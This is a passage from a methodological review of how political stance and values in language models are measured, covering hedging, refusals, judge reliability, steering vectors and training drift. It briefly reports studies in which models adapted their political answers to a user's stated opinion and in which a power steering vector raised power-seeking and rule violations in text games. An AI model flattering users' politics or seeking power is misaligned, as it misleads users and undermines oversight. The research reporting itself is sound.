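| Model B | 15 | 5 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For both A and B, three quarters of the answers that take a side support the policy. But most of B's answers are neutral, so its lean is a quarter of A's. C has a higher lean than B, even though C's answers that take a side are split much more evenly.

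How researchers treat refusals can change the ranking again. If B's 80 neutral answers were refusals, dropping them would raise B's lean from 0.10 to 0.50, above A's.

Reporting the direction separately solves this problem but creates others, including less precise estimates for models that often hedge or refuse. B's direction of 0.50 comes from only 20 answers that take a side, so its 95% margin of error is about 0.38, compared with 0.19 for A. Matching A's precision would take 400 answers from B, including hedges and refusals.

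Direction also depends on which questions a model takes a side on. Suppose half the questions concern popular policies, such as repairing bridges, and half concern contested ones. Models D and E both have a direction of 0.80 on the popular policies. On the contested ones, D splits evenly between the two sides and E stays neutral. D's overall direction is therefore 0.40 and E's is 0.80, even though their directions match on the questions where both take a side. Both have a mean lean of 0.40, so mean lean is the fairer comparison here. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating direction topic by topic, or only on questions where both models take a side.

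Hedging can also lower the score of an answer that still takes a side, as in the rent-cap example. The average score of the side-taking answers then depends on both which side they take and how bluntly they take it, so researchers need to report the two separately.

### Estimating avoidance before leaning

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, separate avoidance from leaning with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that exam boards use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Their first stage estimates the probability that a language model avoids a given question:

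**P(avoid) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))**

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid questions, β is the value of θ at which a model would avoid this particular question half the time, and α determines how sharply the probability of avoidance changes around that point. If α is 1, a model with θ one unit above β would avoid the question 73% of the time.

The formula in the preprint has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus. With a minus, the formula would divide by zero in the first case and give −1.58 in the second, which can't be a probability. This is presumably a misprint, since the team fitted the model with standard software.

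The second stage uses only the questions the model answered and estimates a separate θ for how far left or right those answers are. It uses a *generalized partial credit model*, which handles ordered labels such as "agree" and "strongly agree" without assuming the steps between them are equal. Both stages give more weight to questions that distinguish well between models.

Because each question has its own parameters, this method can in principle compare models that answered different questions, such as D and E. But this works only if a model's chance of answering doesn't depend on what its answer would have been. If a model doesn't answer the questions on which its opinions are least popular, the second stage has no data on those opinions and may place the model too close to the centre.

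Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements about economic and social policy and put them to six models. Two were ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. The other four were liberal and conservative versions of these two, which the team had trained for the purpose. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the free-text answers into four degrees of agreement and a fifth label, "prefer not to answer". These are the shares that received the fifth label:

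| | Original model | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

When the original models did answer, their scores fell between those of their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking sides and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

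Six models are too few to support such a general conclusion, and the team calls the study a pilot. Only two of the models were off the shelf, and both are now badly out of date. Each model responded to every statement 105 times, but repeated answers don't add to the number of models.

The evidence for balance is weaker than the evidence for avoidance. A model can lean clearly to the left and still fall between a version trained on liberal texts and one trained on conservative texts. ChatGPT also took a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, which is little evidence for estimating its leaning. Frequent avoidance does not by itself show balance, since model B avoids taking a side in 80% of its answers and still leans in the same direction as model A.

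### Detecting hedges

To separate hedging from direction, researchers first have to find the hedges, and simple methods often fail.

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions about human rights to which, they argue, the right answer is a plain "yes". The 23 questions had forms such as "Should [group] have the right to a fair/public hearing?", where the group was one of 205 nationalities and stateless peoples. They counted a response as hedging if it brought in an opposing view, even a minimised one. They did not count responses that mentioned the opposing view only to refute it, or that described how well a country protects the right in practice. They separately recorded *non-affirmation*, meaning that the response doesn't amount to a yes.

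Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups but failed to affirm a right for only 2.4%. When it hedged, it usually said yes and then raised an objection. A stance classifier with only the labels "for", "neutral" and "against" would probably mark such an answer as "for", the same as an unqualified yes.

Javed and colleagues also tested for affirmation by searching the answers for the word "yes". By this test, GPT-4.1 Mini failed at least once to affirm a right for 82.5% of the groups. The figure was 11.1% when two LLM judges assessed the meaning of the answers. The model had mostly agreed without saying "yes", so the search was measuring its phrasing.

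Word lists of hedges and certainty markers have similar problems. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested such a list on 85 interviews with four public figures, including the investor Ray Dalio. The list flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as expressing certainty because they contained words such as "never", "certain" and "everyone". An LLM classifier labelled 223 of them (40.8%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. In one, Dalio described himself as "never absolutely totally confident", which the list counted as strong certainty. In another, "certain" appeared only in the phrases "a certain body" and "to a certain degree". Chen had no human labels to settle the disagreements, but the LLM's labels are clearly right in the published examples.

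The study's most striking result is less secure. The monthly correlation between Dalio's negativity and certainty was 0.851 when measured with word lists, but only 0.206 with the LLM's labels. Chen attributes the drop to the word list's errors. But the printed formula for the word-list scores divides each month's total count by the average length of that month's interviews, not by their total length. A month with five interviews would therefore score about five times as high on every list as a month with one, even if Dalio spoke the same way in both.

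If the analysis followed that formula, the number of interviews would make all the scores rise and fall together, which would explain why negative words also correlated with *hedging* words (0.868). The LLM scores were percentages of sentences, so they didn't have this problem. The 40.8% figure doesn't depend on the formula either, and it is the better evidence against word lists.

Even a perfect detector would not show how unsure a model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the statement. Then they checked whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" indicated the same level of confidence across the question sets.

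Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So researchers can't correct a stance score by giving "perhaps" one fixed weight and "probably" another. The tests also concerned a model's confidence in its answers to set tasks, and a model may hedge about abortion for reasons unrelated to confidence.

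### How the request changes the hedging

The same model can hedge heavily or hardly at all, depending on what the user asks for. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) asked eight models 104 questions, each worded five ways. The wordings included a request for what experts generally think, a request for the model's personal position, and a neutral version. Two LLM judges labelled each sentence in the answers as a report of facts or other people's views, an expression of the model's own stance, or filler.

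With the neutral wording, most models hardly ever used phrases such as "I think", but roughly 27% to 48% of their non-filler sentences still expressed a stance. A program that searched for first-person phrases would have missed nearly all of these stances. When the prompt asked for a personal position instead of expert opinion, the share of stance sentences rose for every model, by 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 55 for Gemma 3 27B. Asking for the range of opinions suppressed stances about as well as asking for the experts' view.

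Liu and Ren also checked whether the overall position of an answer stayed the same across three of the wordings. Agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The possible labels were "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "no stance", so a change from neutral to positive lowered the agreement just as a change from negative to positive did. A separate count of reversals would be needed to tell whether the wording changed the direction of the models' answers or just how often they took a side.

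The judges' labels were also not checked against human readers' labels. The measure excluded sentences on which the two judges disagreed. Softly worded opinions are probably the hardest to label, so the measure may understate how much stance the more cautious models express.

Answer formats have a similar effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models received only the story, with no instructions, 21.0% of the responses contained no verdict, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% in two of the structured formats, which asked for a verdict and an explanation.

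Withheld verdicts explain only part of the change. The share of responses that blamed the storyteller alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, a larger drop than the rise in missing verdicts could produce, so the format changed the direction of the judgments as well as their number. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model sorted the free-form responses into verdicts, and two people who checked a deliberately difficult sample agreed on only 66% of the labels.

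Hedging also changes between versions of a model. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that the material given to the model did not support. In paragraphs analysing results, the human originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.10 in GPT-5.2's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's, 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added such qualifications.

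If GPT models do the same in political answers, a newer version could score closer to neutral than an older one even if it expresses the same views. But Liao and colleagues tested only academic writing, and their prompt invited the models to anticipate criticism, which a question about rent caps might not do.

### Rewriting an answer and scoring it again

The most direct way to measure how much hedging distorts a stance score is to rewrite a model's answer with more or fewer hedges, or in a warmer or cooler tone, without changing its recommendation, and then score both versions with the same classifier. No published experiment appears to do this for the stance or value scores of language models' answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

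Experiments on related questions suggest that it could be substantial. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) swapped positive and negative words in human comments and found that two trained classifiers relied on these words, especially when the swap added negative ones to a supportive comment. Some swaps may also have changed the comments' meaning, and these classifiers are much older than today's LLM judges.

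He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, instructed a language model to rewrite social media posts, preserving their meaning, until a stance classifier changed its label. The method worked on several kinds of classifier, including a language model. Because it generates five rewrites at a time, keeps those that make the classifier less certain and repeats the process, its success shows that misleading rewrites exist, but not that an ordinary change of tone would often change the label.

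Other experiments change only the hedging, but they measure something other than stance:

- *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of certainty or uncertainty to answers. LLM judges favoured plain wording over confident wording and penalised uncertain wording most.
- *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that hedged rewrites of a claim significantly changed a fact-checking model's confidence in its verdict. More emphatic rewrites had a weaker effect.
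- Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave revised paragraphs lower scores once the added qualifications, and nothing else, had been taken out.

Hedging lowered the judges' opinion of an answer in the 2024 study but raised the reviewers' opinion of a scientific paragraph. A researcher therefore can't apply a correction for hedging from one task to another.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, which is a different problem from a classifier misreading a reworded answer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) rephrased 239 policy statements, for example from active to passive voice, and asked four small models how far they agreed. Rewrites that preserved the meaning typically moved the answer by between half a point and just over one point on a seven-point scale. The models chose the numbers themselves,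 so this large effect comes from the models and not from a classifier misreading their answers.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could delete "probably" and "though the evidence is still mixed" from the rent-cap answer at the beginning, then ask the judge to score both versions. The score should change somewhat, because the shorter answer expresses firmer support. People need to rate the same pairs to show how much change is correct. If their ratings rise by 0.3 on average and the judge's by 0.8, the judge overstates the effect of removing the hedges by 0.5. Replacing "crisis" with "problem" changes the tone but not the commitment, so ideally it should not change the score at all.

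Judges can also record a view's direction and its firmness separately from the start. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models describe statistical results, had its judge use one flag for a change in the factual claim and another for a change in tone alone. A stance study could similarly give one score to the recommendation and another to how firmly the answer states it.

### When hedging is part of the evidence

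A tendency to present both sides of a contested question could itself be a disposition, and not just a nuisance to remove, if the model shows it across many topics and wordings. Developers deliberately train models to do this, and some of their evaluations grade caveats and refusals. Removing all hedging to find the model's "real" view may therefore discard its most stable disposition.

The evidence for such stability is mixed. In Liu and Ren's study, all eight models expressed more of a stance when the prompt invited one, so their restraint depends on the request. This is consistent with a disposition to present both sides when nobody asks for an opinion. In Wachter and colleagues' study, political training cut ChatGPT's avoidance from 92.55% to less than 2%. Training can therefore remove the habit easily, but this result doesn't show that the original model had been hiding a view, because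 the same training also supplied the opinions that the new versions expressed.

Hedging can also reveal a leaning when a model applies it unequally. Suppose a model writes 100 essays in favour of rent caps and 100 against, as a user requested, so the mean lean is zero. But it adds a caveat to 20% of the essays in favour and 60% of those against. The overall caveat rate is 40%, the same as for a model that adds caveats to 40% of the essays on each side. Only the difference of 40 percentage points between the two sides, with a margin of error of about 12 points, shows that the model argues more freely for rent caps than against them.

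*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* looks for this kind of difference by comparing responses to matching requests, since a single response would not show it. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements.

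The study gives each model two scores. *Sentiment Consistency* is high if the model uses similar rhetoric for both sides, and *Helpfulness Consistency* is high if it gives full answers. A model that hedges everything can do well on the first but not the second. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency and 76.3% on Helpfulness Consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of the existing models, at 47.4% and 87.6%.

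Like OpenAI's bias scores, these measure unequal treatment but not its direction. To infer a leaning, researchers would have to record which side received gentler treatment in each pair and check whether it was usually the same side.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models adapt their politics to the user. Thirteen models commented on invented news events, sometimes after being told the user's political identity or opinion. Three LLM judges scored the political position of each response and flagged four kinds of bias, including *framing bias*, which covers loaded contrasts and hedging that favours one side.

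When the user stated an opinion, the judges more often found that the response ignored trade-offs (38% of responses, up from 18%) or left out one side's facts (28%, up from 9%). These two flags and a third, for moral judgments that go beyond the evidence, were significantly associated with larger shifts in political position. Fu and colleagues don't list framing bias among these flags. The framing bias flag also combines hedging with loaded language, so the study can't show how much asymmetric hedging alone contributes. The study defines this signal sensibly but offers little evidence of how well it works.

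The human-rights study gives a more direct test because its questions are identical except for the group. In four of the seven models, hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. Javed and colleagues report that the group's identity mattered more than whether it was stateless or in a conflict zone. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was above 0.2 for identity in every model and mostly below 0.1 for the other factors.

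That comparison is misleading, because V tends to be larger when there are more categories. With 205 groups and 4,738 answers, chance alone would produce a V of about √(204/4,738), or 0.21. Most models had a V for hedging between 0.20 and 0.24. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.31, was well above chance, so the evidence that its hedging varies with the group is strong. Some of the other significant results are doubtful, because hedges were so rare. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, hedged for only about five of the 205 groups, too few for the usual significance test to be reliable.

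Unequal hedging is easiest to interpret on questions like these, where every group should get the same answer. On most political questions, one side's claims may deserve more caveats because the evidence for them is weaker. When two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full scientific papers, they found that most of the claims it had retracted were overstated, but most of the qualifications it had added were redundant. A model that adds more caveats to essays against rent caps might favour the policy, or it might be responding to weaker arguments in those essays. To tell which, researchers would need to compare claims with equally strong evidence on each side and see whether the difference in caveats remains.

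## Models trained or steered towards a known leaning

If a stance score measures a disposition, training a model to favour rent caps should raise the model's score, and training that changes only its style should not. In the measurement formula, the score should change with V but not with H.

A complete test needs copies of one model trained in both ways. One copy learns from answers that support rent caps more strongly. Another learns from hedged rewrites of the model's own answers, with the same recommendations. Suppose that two judges give these copies the following (invented) scores:

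| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Copy trained to favour caps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Copy trained to hedge | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both judges detect the training in favour of caps, but only the hedging copy shows that judge Q mistakes caution for weaker support. Most studies have tested only whether a judge detects a known leaning.

Training also teaches a model the phrases that go with a position, so a higher score may mean only that the model has learned those phrases. Researchers can check this by testing the model on topics and formats that the training did not cover.

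### Four measures and two trained models

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, scored 28 models in four ways. Twenty were chat models, and six were *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to answer users. The other two, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, were trained towards a known leaning, as Rozado (2024) describes in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. LeftwingGPT is a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on text from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning authors, and left-leaning answers to political questions. RightwingGPT was trained on text from *National Review*, conservative authors and right-leaning answers. Each training set had about seven million tokens.

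These are the four measures:

- **Vocabulary:** whether a model's two-word phrases resemble those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.
- **Viewpoints:** whether its policy recommendations on 27 topics are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, according to GPT-4o mini.
- **Sentiment:** how positively it writes about 290 politicians, judges and journalists of known affiliation, again according to GPT-4o mini.
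- **Orientation tests:** its average results on three political questionnaires, each taken ten times.

For the vocabulary measure, Rozado picked the 1,000 phrases most typical of each party and compared their frequencies using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. This averages two sets of frequencies, measures how far each set lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. Suppose the only phrases were "gun violence" and "tax increases", and Democrats used them in a ratio of 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and a model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09. A negative score means the model is closer to the Democrats.

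| | Chat models | Base models | LeftwingGPT | RightwingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Democratic | Mildly Democratic | Strongly Democratic | Slightly Republican |
| Viewpoints | Left | Mildly left | Left | Right |
| Sentiment | Favours the left | Mildly favours the left | Favours the left | Favours the right |
| Orientation tests | Left on average | Near the centre | Left | Right |

All four measures recovered the intended leaning of both trained models. A model may write more negatively about some politicians because of what they have done, but that can't explain why LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT have different sentiment scores, since both wrote about the same 290 people.

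In the vocabulary comparison, RightwingGPT used Republican phrases "only slightly" more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican phrases such as "balanced budget". Another possible explanation is that LeftwingGPT is more partisan than RightwingGPT. If the first explanation is right, a politically neutral model would score as mildly Democratic, so a score of zero would not indicate neutrality.

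Rozado also tested the vocabulary measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. But a high correlation can't show which score corresponds to no bias.

### Agreement that comes with the design

The four measures agree, but they are not fully independent, because three of them score overlapping sets of generated text. The viewpoint measure uses the policy recommendations, the sentiment measure uses the commentary on public figures, and the vocabulary measure uses both. If the prompts tend to elicit left-leaning proposals, the viewpoint and vocabulary scores will both move left. GPT-4o mini also produced both the viewpoint and sentiment labels, and Rozado does not describe comparing those labels with human ones.

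The orientation tests were the only measure applied to separate text and the only one to give a different result for base models. This is probably because base models often answer incoherently. In Rozado's 2024 study, automated labels matched his own for 93% of the chat models' answers but only 56% of the base models'. The base models' results were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers.

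A model can score near the centre because it is moderate or because its answers are noisy. The third trained model in the 2024 study, DepolarizingGPT, learned to combine ideas from both sides and scored near the centre. The base models also scored near the centre, but because their answers cancelled out.

One way to tell whether a model's central score reflects centrism or a weak signal is to ask the model to play a political character and see whether the score moves. *Navigating the digital spectrum* uses this check and concludes that one model's central position reflects a weak signal. The result can also depend on the character's politics. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), right-wing authoritarian characters moved every model's questionnaire results as intended, but left-wing libertarian characters had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic scores.

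### Topics outside the training

A model trained to favour gun rights might learn only what to write about guns. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) tested whether the effect spreads, using Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Here are the results for one of the two models after left-leaning or right-leaning training on guns alone:

| Questions about | Left-leaning answers after left training | Left-leaning answers after right training | Neutral answers after right training | Right-leaning answers after right training |
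|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 97.9% | 2.3% | 9.4% | 88.3% |
| The economy | 97.4% | 28.3% | 16.5% | 55.2% |
| Immigration | 85.2% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 38.8% |
| Race | 96.7% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Science | 66.3% | 21.0% | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| Gender | 93.6% | 52.1% | 30.2% | 17.6% |

The training clearly affected answers on topics the training data did not cover. But on science and race, answers after right-leaning training were more often neutral than right-leaning, so some of the apparent shift was from left-leaning to neutral answers.

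Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this generalization inside four small models. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of each model on each of six topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the simplest computing units in the network. About 4% of the neurons, which they called "general political neurons", differed strongly in activity between the copies on every topic.

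They then recorded the activity of these neurons in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted it into the original as the original generated text. The original's scores moved right across topics. Inserting the activity of neurons tied to a single topic mainly moved the score on that topic. Freezing the general neurons during training limited how far the leaning spread to other topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, right-leaning training on one topic moved scores on the others by an average of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.42 with the neurons frozen. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper calls it a mitigation of about 20%. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spread.

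So something shared between topics affects the scores, but the scoring makes it hard to identify. GPT-4o mini had to label every answer as left-leaning or right-leaning, with no neutral option. In one training example from the paper, the question is whether the American criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The "right-leaning" answer concedes that unfair treatment may occur and recommends judging each case on its evidence. A judge with a neutral option might well have labelled this answer neutral. With only two labels, a model that had only become more cautious when discussing racism could appear to have moved right.

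The prompts also told the models to write from "a leaning perspective" and to make the leaning recognisable. The scores therefore measure which side a model picks when told to lean, not whether it leans without that instruction. Zhang and colleagues added two outside questionnaires, but they reworded the items to resemble the training questions, so the questionnaires are a weak test of new formats.

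Training a model on a preference unrelated to politics should not change its political scores. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer southern ones. The two copies gave similar ratings on most of the nine political questions and did not show the liberal and conservative shifts that the researchers had predicted. But both occasionally gave "radical" answers, so such training can still affect political answers.

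### New formats, languages and tasks

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that scores can reflect more than a learned way of talking, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They studied ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security. Models answered thousands of real user questions, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise one value. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value.

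For each value, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over those that did not. The difference is a *value vector*, a direction in that activity. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should make it express the value more. Each value has an "intrinsic" vector, from answers without the instruction, and a "prompted" one, from answers with it.

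These are the average increases for Qwen2.5 7B across the ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free text (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the part shared with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the part shared with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The vectors came from English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. They changed how the model resolved dilemmas between competing values. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records harmful choices, the power vector increased power-seeking and rule violations, while the benevolence vector reduced both. Learned phrases alone can't easily explain changes in so many tasks.

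The intrinsic vector moved the questionnaire score by 35% of its range but the free-text score by only 10%. The researchers chose where and how strongly to apply the vectors based partly on their effect on the questionnaire, which probably made that effect look larger.

The last two rows of the table also suggest that the questionnaire partly measured how readily the model followed instructions. With the shared part removed, the prompted vector had over three times the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire, but about the same effect on free text. Han and colleagues found that the remaining part of the prompted vector pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Steering a model in that direction made it follow instructions better even in translation, where the values were irrelevant.

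These experiments show that a model has an internal direction that affects how it expresses a value across tasks, but not how much the model favours that value without steering. The same limit applies to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a similar intervention shifted political answers across languages and paraphrased prompts.

### When steering changes the wording

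Steering a model towards a party can change the register of its answer without changing its position. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction inside Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then used this direction to steer the model towards each party as it completed 150 political prompts.

Pushing the model left or right reversed some of its positions. It continued the prompt "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage when Tam pushed it left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed it right. But it opposed repealing Obamacare in both cases, citing a Democratic senator when pushed left and medical associations when pushed right. A good stance judge should give the two Obamacare answers the same score, while a vocabulary measure may not.

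When steered left, the model called expanding the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, although the idea's main supporters are Democrats. When steered right, it called expansion a power grab by Trump but defended its constitutionality. The steering direction came from how politicians of each party write, so a steered model won't necessarily express the party's positions. Tam gives examples of these patterns but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how often steering changed only the style.

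Internal measurements are also an imperfect standard for checking text scores. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that a chat model's output was off-centre by 0.169 on a similar partisan axis, but the offset did not correspond to any political stance in its answers.

### Stance scores during ordinary training

Ordinary training data can give a model a leaning that its developers did not intend. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked stance scores through the training of small Llama and Qwen models. At each stage, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

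The models first learned from example answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised support by 15 points. These changes match the training data, since 72.3% of sampled WildChat texts on the relevant topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The scores clearly detect a change in what the model writes, but the rise in neutral answers could reflect more hedging rather than a change in leaning.

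Next, the models learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the standard datasets, the two answers differ mostly in length, tone or style and only slightly in stance, so this training should hardly change a score that doesn't depend on style. This makes the experiment the nearest available substitute for the hedging copy in the rent-cap example.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal, but with one dataset, support rose by 5 to 11 points on abortion and by 1 to 27 points on climate change, depending on the training algorithm. The 27-point rise is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Either GPT-4o reacted to the new style, or the small differences in stance added up. Only human labels of the answers before and after training could show which.

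The researchers then deliberately built pairs that differed in stance. Training on pairs that favoured immigration raised support by 53 points with an algorithm called DPO, but had no effect with another, PPO. Reversing the pairs under PPO lowered support by only 2 points. GPT-4o detected the change under DPO, so the classifier probably didn't cause the weak PPO results. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. One-sided training data therefore doesn't guarantee a model with a known leaning, and an unchanged score may mean that the training failed.

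*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared training documents with the finished models' opinions for three model families whose training data is public and largely separate. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents' stances on eight policy issues, with an F1 of 0.81 against human labels on 200 documents. For each issue, the researchers subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total of both, so neutral documents did not affect the result.

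The study measured the models' opinions by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, using paraphrases and reversed versions to catch models that tend to agree with everything. The F1 of 0.81 therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier labels a model's free text.

The stances of the documents and models correlated at 0.88 on average across seven pairs of models and datasets. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the confidence intervals are wide, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The result is consistent with models absorbing the leaning of their data, but Ceron and colleagues rightly call it an association that doesn't prove cause.

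### Large differences and small ones

A measure that separates LeftwingGPT from RightwingGPT can detect large, deliberate differences in leaning, but it may not accurately measure the much smaller differences between commercial models.

Suppose each model's style adds an error to the score a judge gives it, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge will almost never misorder two trained models whose true scores are −0.8 and +0.8, but it will misorder two commercial models with true scores of −0.35 and −0.30 about 36% of the time. Collecting more answers won't remove this error.

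The trained pair is also unusually easy to compare because both models are copies of GPT-3.5. They probably hedge and format their answers in many of the same ways, unlike commercial models from different companies. The same applies to the liberal and conservative copies that Wachter and colleagues used to calibrate their two-stage model.

In Rozado's combined ranking of the 20 chat models, four of the five least biased have 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small even by the standards of the time. They may be more balanced, or they may write less coherently. Rozado suggests that incoherence could weaken the base models' scores. But a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters ranks 16th, and Rozado warns that a different mix of measures might change the ranking.

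Researchers could test whether a judge detects small differences in leaning by training copies of a model on mixtures with 50%, 55% and 60% left-leaning answers, with a blunt and a hedged version of each. People would first need to confirm that the training worked. If the judge then ranked the copies correctly regardless of style, its ratings of commercial models would be much more credible.

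## Value labels applied to real conversations

Even a model with a known leaning is usually tested on questions that researchers wrote. AI companies can also score the answers their products give to real users, as OpenAI did when it estimated how often ChatGPT shows political bias. Anthropic has used Claude models to label the values in hundreds of thousands of Claude's conversations, in 2025 and again in 2026.

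### Values in the Wild

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Many requests, such as one for the chemical formula for photosynthesis, give a model little opportunity to express values. So the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rate each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. In a purely subjective conversation, a user might ask whether to move to a rural homestead or keep a tech job in the city. The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

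Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated in each conversation, using one to four words per value, or output "none". It found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that "appears to influence" a response to a subjective question. They judge this from observable patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's inner properties, so their labels describe expressed values. But they suggest that the values that stay stable across tasks, such as helpfulness, may guide Claude much as psychologists think values guide people. The labels alone can't support this, because a house style would also stay stable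 across tasks.

In one example that the researchers took from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user wants shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. The chatbot's labels are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, which almost any adequate answer would have received. A second labeling prompt that looked only for explicitly stated values returned "none".

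In the other example, a user asks for proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot replies that a language model shouldn't take a position on a religious matter, then describes both views. The reply's labels include epistemic humility and neutrality. A stance study would have treated the same sentences as hedging.

Six reviewers checked the values a model had extracted from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted them for 79 of the conversations (98.8%). The reviewers thought of the values they would have listed, then checked that the model's list covered these and that its reasoning was sound. This shows that the labels are reasonable, but not that a second reader would have chosen the same ones. Someone who would have written "honesty" may well accept "transparency" after seeing it on the list. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did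 not test how well the reviewers agreed with each other.

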